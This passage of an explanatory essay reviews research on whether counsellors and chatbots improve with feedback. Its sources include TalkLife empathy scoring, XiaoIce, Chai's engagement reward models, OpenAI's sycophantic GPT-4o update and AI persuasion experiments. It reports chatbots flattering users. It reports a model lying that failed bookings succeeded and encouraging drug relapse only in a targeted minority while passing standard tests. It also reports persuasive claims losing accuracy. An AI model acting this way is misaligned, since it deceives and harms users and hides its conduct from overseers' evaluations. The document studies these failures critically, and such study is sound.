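Experienced therapists were also slightly better at keeping patients. The odds that a patient would leave after one or two sessions fell by about 2% per year of experience.

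Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt they had kept developing throughout their careers, and other research showing that therapists overestimate how effective they are.

### Supporters on an online platform

On TalkLife, an online network for people with mental health problems, ordinary users rather than trained therapists reply to one another's posts. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) examined whether these supporters became more empathic over time. They scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three features, for a maximum of 6. The table shows their examples for a post by someone about to have an anxiety attack.

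| Feature | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

Eight trained workers scored about 10,000 replies from TalkLife and Reddit. The researchers then trained a language model to reproduce these scores. It matched the workers' scores for 80% to 88% of TalkLife replies, depending on the feature, and the researchers ran it on 235,000 exchanges.

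The average reply scored only 1.09. Over three years, supporters' scores for emotional reactions fell by 36%, while their other two scores hardly changed. To check that newcomers and drop-outs were not causing this pattern, the researchers grouped supporters by starting year and included only those who had written at least ten posts and stayed for at least a year.

These scores measure what supporters wrote, not whether it helped. A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores zero, so supporters who had learned to give excellent advice without condolences would seem to have got worse. Still, the scores have some connection to what people wanted, since people were 79% more likely to start following a supporter after a reply that scored at least 1 than after one that scored 0.

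### Regular cues and clear feedback

Experience clearly makes people better at some things. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other experts whose intuition worked well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions under which a professional's intuition deserves trust.

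First, the situation must contain cues that reliably predict what happens next. Nurses in intensive care can often tell that a newborn has an infection before the blood test does, because sick babies look and behave differently in consistent ways. Share prices offer no such cues, so decades of trading do not produce trustworthy intuitions about a share. Second, people must be able to learn the cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Chess players get this kind of feedback when they overlook a trap and lose a piece on the next move.

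Conversation often meets the first condition. Kahneman and Klein note that anyone can hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone. Conversation meets the second condition much less often. Suppose a woman advises a friend to confront her mother about an old grievance. The friend thanks her, as she would for almost any advice. If mother and daughter are on good terms by the spring, the advice may have helped, or they may have made up in spite of it. If the confrontation goes badly, the friend may take her next problem to someone else without saying why. The woman could give such advice for forty years and become more confident without getting any better at it, because she would hear mostly thanks.

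Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease and made his predictions come true.

They write that psychotherapists may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but that feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". This fits the finding by Goldberg and colleagues that therapists improved only at keeping patients, and only a little. When a patient doesn't come back after the first session, the therapist knows by the following week.

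An objection is that these therapists could look up their patients' scores at any time. But a score shows that a patient is doing better, not what made the difference, and patients vary too much for one therapist to work that out. Improvement had a standard deviation of 1.10 between patients. Suppose that one way of opening the first session raised improvement by 0.2, which would be a large gain for such a small change. If a therapist tried it on n patients and the usual opening on another n, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of

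1.10 × √(2/n).

A therapist would need about 240 patients per group for the gain to reach twice the standard error, where it begins to stand out from chance. The average therapist in the data had 39 patients. With 20 in each group, the standard error would be 0.35, and the better opening could easily look worse.

Supporters on TalkLife get quicker feedback, because the people they reply to can like a reply. Replies with strong emotional reactions or interpretations got 45% more likes than replies without them. Replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes, but 47% more answers. A supporter who wrote for likes would therefore learn to stop asking questions. But supporters asked about as many questions as before and became less warm, even though warm replies got more likes, so they seem to have learned little from the likes.

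Tiredness may have mattered more. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022), by several of the same researchers, suggests that supporters wear out and reports that empathy declined even within a 30-minute experiment.

Votes on Reddit contain still less information about empathy. *Expecting Empathy* (Wang and Juan, 2026) examined the top-ranked replies to people who were upset about a hard decision they faced. Replies with more votes were slightly less empathic (correlation −0.075), but the relationship became slightly positive once the analysis controlled for length, type of post and forum.

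### Practice with feedback

If poor feedback holds counsellors back, better feedback should help. Goldberg and several of his co-authors also studied an agency that tracked outcomes closely and encouraged deliberate practice (rehearsing particular skills just beyond one's current ability and correcting the mistakes). The results suggested that therapists can improve with experience. This was a case study of one agency, so something else about it may explain the results.

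Feedback can also change what people write within minutes. Sharma and colleagues showed three computer science students with no training in counselling where certain replies had scored low and what a better reply might include. The students' rewritten versions scored 3.0 out of 6, up from 0.8, but the feedback came close to telling them which phrases earn points. In the 2022 experiment with 300 supporters, those who had help from an AI system while writing expressed more empathy, and the gains were larger for those who found such replies hard to write. This does not show that they would still write better without the system.

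Automated feedback of this kind is useful only if a model can judge empathic writing well. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, the research behind Northwestern University's 2026 announcement. They took 200 written conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to be supportive. Three communication experts, three language models and many online workers rated the conversations on 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

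The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median across the questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the online workers.

The model's 0.60 does not show that it judges better than an expert. The researchers compared the model's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's and so easier to agree with. They also gave the model a description of empathic communication and, for each set of conversations, three examples scored by experts. On one important question, whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, the model's agreement with the experts was only 0.17, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51.

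Averaging the workers' ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level, probably because many workers erred in the same direction. Their average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive, but one worker counted it as validating the person's emotions.

The experts may not be the right standard, however. For some conversations, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies. On six questions, the workers' ratings agreed with theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the workers and the people with the problems were both simply being generous. But the result could also mean that experts, and models that agree with them, recognise textbook empathy better than they recognise what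 comforts a particular person. The experts were also three of the paper's authors. Matthew Groh, another author, told Kellogg Insight, in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), that models are only as reliable as the rating scheme they apply.

Groh attributes the models' success to having seen very many attempts to make someone feel heard. Volume may not be the full explanation. Nobody gave the models a record of which attempts worked, but their training text probably also includes counselling manuals, research on comforting people, and posts describing what a friend said that helped or hurt. A model can therefore learn from some of the feedback that counsellors seldom get from their clients.

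### What many counsellors' records reveal together

The therapist in the example above could not tell which opening worked better. If all 6,591 patients were split between the two openings, the standard error would be 0.027, and a gain of 0.2 would be clear. A pooled record can therefore reveal things that no contributor could have learned from their own cases.

Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied 80,885 conversations that 408 trained counsellors held over a year for an American text-message crisis service. Afterwards, the service asked each person whether they felt better, the same or worse, and 15,555 answered. The researchers ranked the 113 counsellors who had enough rated conversations and compared the top 40 with the bottom 40. The share of conversations that left the person feeling better ranged from 66% to 86% among the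 top counsellors and from 42% to 59% among the bottom ones.

Part of this gap must be luck, because some counsellors had as few as 16 rated conversations. Someone who really helps 60% of people would often score anywhere from 48% to 72% on so few. But luck would hardly make the two groups write differently, and they did. The researchers compared replies to nearly identical opening messages:

| In reply to similar openings | More successful | Less successful |
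|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Checked their understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asked about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanked the person | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Used softening words such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |

The more successful counsellors also got to the main problem sooner and spent more of the conversation on what to do about it. Their language differed more between conversations that ended well and those that ended badly, which suggests they noticed when things were going wrong and changed their approach. Their replies were less formulaic, whereas most chatbot replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' studies followed one template.

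These are correlations, and copying the habits might not reproduce the results. People who felt better may also have been more willing to answer the question, which measured only how they felt right afterwards. The habits also don't explain most of what happened. The researchers' best model, using only the counsellor's side of the first 80% of each conversation, picked the more successful of two conversations about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

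Machines have an advantage over people with weak patterns like these. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein argue that the formulas did better because statistical analysis can find cues too faint for a person to notice, and a formula applies them the same way every time.

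A company with a popular chatbot could go further than Althoff and colleagues by varying the replies at random, asking users a month later how things had turned out, and training the model on the answers. Random variation would also show whether a habit such as checking one's understanding helps, or is just easier in conversations that are already going well.

But Kahneman and Klein also list what a formula needs, including many similar cases, fairly stable conditions, and a reliable measure of success. Companies have many similar cases, but success is harder to measure because thumbs-up ratings are much easier to collect than reports of how a quarrel ended. A large enough record will show what earns approval just as efficiently as what helps.

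## Chatbots trained on the reactions of millions of users

Companies with popular chatbots have far more recorded conversations than any counselling service. When they train a chatbot on these records, it learns from aggregate interaction, and what it learns depends on which reactions the company counts as success.

### From a reaction to a reward

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has fallen out with his sister, and the chatbot replies that he has every right to be angry. The company first logs the exchange and what he does next, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, asking for a different reply, writing back or closing the app.

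Developers then turn his reaction into a label, usually 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one. As in preference training, they fit a second model to many such labels. This reward model estimates

R(reply) = P(label is 1, given the reply and the conversation before it).

The reward model can score replies that nobody has reacted to yet, so one man's thumbs-up on a reply about his sister can affect what the chatbot tells thousands of other people about theirs.

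Developers commonly use the scores in two ways. They can have the chatbot write several replies to each message and send only the highest-scoring one, which leaves its weights unchanged, or they can adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

In ordinary preference training, paid raters often choose between replies to a stranger's message, whereas users judge replies to their own. Users know much more about the situation, but they also have more reason to enjoy hearing that they are right. If a man writes about his sister, she could correct his account, but she doesn't get to rate the reply.

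### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, and by July 2018 it had 660 million users in five countries, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). Its designers gave it the character of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. They had analysed millions of users' conversations and found that the users who did not swear, bully or make inappropriate requests were mostly young women.

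Microsoft added an empathy component to XiaoIce in 2018. This set of programs labelled each message's topic, purpose, emotion and opinion. When a user discussing a singer called Ashin wrote that he neither liked nor disliked "him", the component replaced "him" with the singer's name before labelling the message. It then added what XiaoIce had stored about the user, such as his age and interests, and used this information to describe a suitable reply, for example a cheerful one that stayed on the subject. Another program ranked hundreds of candidate replies, partly by how well they matched this description.

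Microsoft trained the ranking program on replies that people had scored from 0 to 2. For a user who had failed an exam, "Don't worry, try it next time" scored 1, and "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" scored 2. A 2 meant that the reply was both empathetic and likely to drive the conversation forward, so a reply that comforted someone enough to let them go to sleep would have been hard to score. For comments on users' photographs, Microsoft based the scores on how often users responded to each comment in its logs.

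The main measure of success was the average number of turns in a session. Zhou and colleagues averaged it over one to six months, because some tricks, such as repeatedly asking what the user means, lengthen a conversation but drive people away later. The first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 turns, and the 2016, 2017 and 2018 versions each averaged 23. Conversations between people averaged 9 in the company's own user study.

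XiaoIce's much longer conversations do not show that it has more social skill than people. People also end conversations because they have got what they wanted or have to go to work, whereas a chatbot never has to leave. The longest text conversation with XiaoIce lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, and Microsoft introduced a 30-minute timeout to make users take breaks. Zhou and colleagues worried that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, which no human has, could make people addicted. Longer conversations are also not always more satisfying. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that users' ratings of a different chatbot rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell.

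The empathy component did not noticeably change the number of turns, which had already reached 23 two years earlier. In a test on the social network Weibo, active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many users a version without the component attracted over the same period, so it is unclear how much of this growth the component caused.

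### What brought Chai's users back

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on users' behaviour. It had further trained the chatbot, a model with 6 billion weights, on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

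The labels came from what users did anyway. In one version, every reply counted as good except the last one or two before the user stopped writing. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user asked the app to generate a different one. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

More data made the reward model better at lengthening conversations. Compared with the same chatbot without a reward model, the increase in average length was roughly

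11.4 × log₁₀(number of labelled replies) − 50.3 percent,

plus about 14 points after the researchers let the reward model see more of the conversation. Each doubling of the data therefore added about 3.4 points. With 24 million labelled replies, conversations were about 50% longer. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points, while ten times as much data added 11.

So the system did get better by drawing on more people's reactions, and it had not levelled off at 24 million. But what it got better at was keeping people talking. When the researchers followed new users for thirty days, they found that this was not the best way to bring people back:

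| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would write back produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. The developers' choice of which reaction to train on can therefore change a system a great deal, even when the users and the chatbot are the same.

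Neither measure shows whether the users were better off. Someone may return every evening for a month because the app helps, or because they have stopped calling their friends. Conversation length also depends on more than what the chatbot writes, since delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the cost of truth or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

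OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used its memory of past chats and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

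A small change in the weight given to each training signal can make a chatbot more agreeable. Suppose a user wants to resign in a rage, and the chatbot could either agree or suggest sleeping on it. The cautious reply scores 1 point higher on the main signal, and the agreeable reply scores 2 points higher on the thumbs-up signal. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total and the thumbs-up signal the rest, the cautious reply comes out ahead by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the main signal makes up 60%, the agreeable reply comes out ahead by 0.2 points, and training pushes the chatbot towards agreeing.

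Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

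By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

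If most people enjoy agreement a little too much, more ratings would not have helped, because averaging does not remove a shared error. There were few testers, but their errors were different from those of the users. They had spent a lot of time with the models and were not asking for advice about their own lives.

The reports do not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift, but it did not publish a comparison with a version trained without that feedback.

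### Manipulating only the users it works on

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a chatbot's only reward is user approval. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle.

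In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and gave it higher ratings if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage them. In another set, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

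Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users do so. The chatbot learned to encourage relapse in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

This follows from the reward. The chatbot would please 98% of users by advising everyone well, and 2% by encouraging everyone. It could please all of them only by telling the two groups apart, and the reward did not penalize this. It distinguished them using short descriptions of each user, which implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. According to Williams and colleagues, the result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

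Part of a good counsellor's skill is working out from a few lines what sort of person is writing and adapting to them. The chatbot learned a form of this skill from feedback alone, and used it in ways that harmed the people it identified. The experiment therefore supports one part of the strong claim, because it shows that training on many users can teach a model to treat a small minority differently from the average. But the harm also shows that this ability does not guarantee better treatment.

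Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way than users, who reveal a lot about themselves when they ask for help. A chatbot usually has no information about a rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

Standard tests did not detect the problem well. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores were often no worse than before training. For the model that targeted 2% of users, they found no difference. A test that averages over typical conversations will miss behaviour that only a few kinds of user trigger.

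The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, not how common they are. The model is also small and old, although the researchers found similar behaviour after training larger models with up to 27 billion weights.

### Advice that people prefer

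Later experiments examined how sycophantic advice affects real people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often eleven models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

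That comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers selected cases in which the forum's readers had blamed the writer. But the models had the same text as those readers, and they defended the writer about half the time.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half had a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other half had one that did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the second, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

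Two further experiments, with 1,605 participants, used invented conflicts and found larger effects. A friendlier or more mechanical tone made no significant difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that the advice came from a human or an AI. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

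People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In the live experiment, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some participants in the experiments described sycophantic models as objective or honest. A company that trained on these ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to reconcile.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The difference between the groups may therefore arise partly because the critical chatbot made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. That would count in favour of candid chatbots and make sycophancy look less harmful. The experiment also measured intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone later apologised. Some participants may have been in the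 right.

The same pattern appears in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgments with the chatbot's, or taking over actions that ought to express their own values.

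Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Where users' beliefs were at risk, Claude mostly confirmed what they already thought, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. In some conversations, Claude declared a user's husband a narcissist after hearing only one side of a quarrel, which is a poor basis for that judgment. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, which users sent. Some users later returned and expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of such regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, because people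 may not return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

To see how users felt at the time, the researchers examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, for all three kinds of disempowerment.

This does not prove that users like being disempowered. They choose which conversations to rate, and someone whose side the chatbot has taken may be more likely to leave a rating. A conversation with the potential for harm also may not cause any, since a woman who asks for help wording a difficult message may know exactly what she wants to tell her father. But the result agrees with the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, which avoid the first problem because they assigned people to chatbots at random.

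### Whether a better signal would solve the problem

None of this is evidence against learning from many users in itself. As the number of reactions grew, Chai's system became better at what its developers rewarded. If they had rewarded real help, it might have become better at helping. On this view, companies should keep training on millions of conversations but reward something other than momentary approval.

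Chatbots could also be trained on delayed outcomes. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI announced that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and Cheng and colleagues recommend training for long-term social outcomes. This would detect advice that users come to regret, as when a man enjoys hearing that his sister is to blame but later misses her. It would miss bad advice that users remain satisfied with. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them and did not express regret. Many would probably have given another positive rating if a company had asked them a month later.

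Returning users are an even weaker sign of benefit, since people return to things that harm them. A better measure would be whether the brother and sister are speaking again and, ideally, what she thinks of how he handled it. Nobody in these studies collected this information. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A reward based only on the user's satisfaction does little to encourage either.

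Another option is expert review. In April 2025, a few testers noticed something that users' reactions had not revealed, and OpenAI has since committed to letting such impressions block a release. But experts cannot read millions of conversations, so developers use other models to apply the experts' standards. Williams and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was worse at recognising.

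Developers can also write down how a chatbot should behave and train it to comply. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April update, so principles help only if developers enforce them in training and testing. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a filter that followed a list of written principles was not clearly better than the others. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model explicitly trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies still sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

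Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. The constitution directs Claude to draw on what humanity has learned about being a positive presence in someone's life. It treats flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful, and honesty and support for a person's other relationships as signs of care.

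This argument appeals to aggregate data instead of aggregate interaction. People have written about good and bad friends for thousands of years, often long after the events, when they knew how things had turned out, whereas a thumbs-up records how someone felt in the first minute. The constitution states an aim, though, and only outcomes can show whether a model trained on it is good for people.

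If experts, principles and old books supply the standard, users' reactions contribute less to a chatbot's skill than the strong claim about breadth suggests. They may be most useful for finding failures. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Chai's researchers found that a reward model trained to avoid replies with one or two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%. One trained to seek four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could have been chance. People who dislike a reply have often noticed a real fault in it, such as a misunderstood question, whereas people who like one may have noticed only that it agreed with them.

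### Pooling what every copy learns

A chatbot talks to millions of people at once through identical copies of one model. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that this gives digital systems an advantage over people, because copies can share what each has learned directly. Two counsellors can only describe their experience to each other. Copies of a model have the same weights, so developers can work out how each conversation would change those weights and apply the average change to all of them:

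new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n,

where gᵢ is the adjustment that conversation i calls for and η sets the size of the step. Developers already train models this way, by splitting the data between many machines. The proposal is to do the same with conversations as they happen, so that what one copy learned from a widow in Leeds in the morning would help another copy with a widower in Osaka that night.

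By 2018, Microsoft had stored more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from XiaoIce's conversations, after filtering out personal information, and the chatbot took 70% of its replies from this collection. This was a simple way to learn from users, since a reply that had suited one user could reach another without any change to a model's weights. Irvine and colleagues planned to go further with a "data fly-wheel", using the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

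The larger systems that developers have described combine data from many users and learn from it in batches. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and used thumbs-up data from users in at least one of them, which it later withdrew. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still played a central role in training, alongside examples that developers generate from written principles. The notes a chatbot keeps about one user do not add to this combined data. It is hard to judge from outside how much the leading chatbots of late 2026 learn from use, since companies publish little about which conversations they train on.

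The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that pooling feedback does not necessarily favour the average user, since 2% of users were enough to teach the model a separate way of treating them. If those users had rewarded good advice suited to their circumstances, the model could presumably have learned to give it. For this to happen, the model must be able to recognise such people from what they write, and enough of them must have given feedback.

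Pooling also spreads mistakes. A counsellor with a bad idea can try it on a few dozen clients before someone objects, whereas OpenAI's April update reached ChatGPT users around the world within two days.

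## Persuading people against expert human persuaders

Approval ratings and consensus scoring depend on which answers people like or choose. Persuasion experiments instead compare people's opinions before and after a conversation to measure its effect.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested AI against highly skilled persuaders. In their first three experiments, paid participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age or legalising assisted suicide. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI arguing for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

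The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and eleven continental champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. There were also two groups of ordinary people, one a random sample and the other drawn from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

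| Persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their results improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

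In a fourth experiment, which measured behavior, eighteen canvassers asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their firm's team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same request to other participants. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence, nearly three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 12.8 pence, but the AI's lead of 10.8 pence is too large to attribute to chance. The request was also much smaller than one for a monthly donation.

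### Whether the AI beat the best individual

These results are averages, so a few people could still have outdone the AI. To check, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates, which covered 275 people, reached the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9, for a coached debater.

This is less conclusive than it sounds, because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. To allow for luck, the statistical method pulls each person's result towards the average of their group. The share of a person's difference from that average that remains is roughly

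τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ is the real spread of skill within the group, σ is how much the results of single conversations vary, and n is the number of conversations. The researchers put τ at about 0.7 points. If σ is 15 points, which is a guess, only 4% of a debater's difference from the average remains after 18 conversations. Even a brilliant debater would then get an estimate close to everyone else's. (The value of τ comes from the data, though, and would have been larger if the groups had contained many brilliant persuaders.)

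Another check did not use this adjustment. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 of the 318 results would have been significantly above it by luck, but only three were. Most of the persuaders must therefore have been worse than the AI, though one or two may have matched it. The researchers could test this by giving the top scorers more conversations. With 400 each, the typical error would be about 0.75 points (15/√400), small enough to tell a persuader who matches the AI from one who is four points behind.

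This is still better evidence of surpassing individuals than GPT-4.5's lead over 555 Americans in judging social norms, because the debaters knew their task, had prepared for it, and could earn money by doing it well.

### Where the advantage comes from

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models wait about as long as a debater and write about as little, and those models lost their lead over the coached debaters.

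Slowing the AI also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of people and AI, those that made more claims moved opinions further, and this relationship accounted for 89% of the differences between groups. But the experiment changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it does not show that the claims alone made the difference.

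Coaching increased the debaters' claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, so the coached debaters seem to have made fewer than five. They matched the slowed AI's persuasiveness with less than half as many claims, and may therefore have been more persuasive per claim.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compares other possible sources of the advantage. In this earlier study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The models moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. The table shows how much various changes added.

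| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining, which stands for a larger model and more text | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.5 |
| Training on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same, in commercial models | 0.6 |
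| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the other person's mind, then used it to pick the most promising reply. Chai Research had used the same method to keep users talking. This is learning from aggregate interaction, with a change of opinion as the measure of success. The method worked better than imitating successful conversations. One reason may be that some conversations succeed because the other person was easy to persuade, and a model learns little from copying those. The gain was smaller for commercial models, which suggests that their developers' own training had already provided much of the same benefit.

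The number of factual claims again mattered a great deal, accounting for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between all the versions tested. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling a model to tailor its argument to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

The extra claims were less reliable. Another model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of changes would move opinions by 15.9 points, but that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

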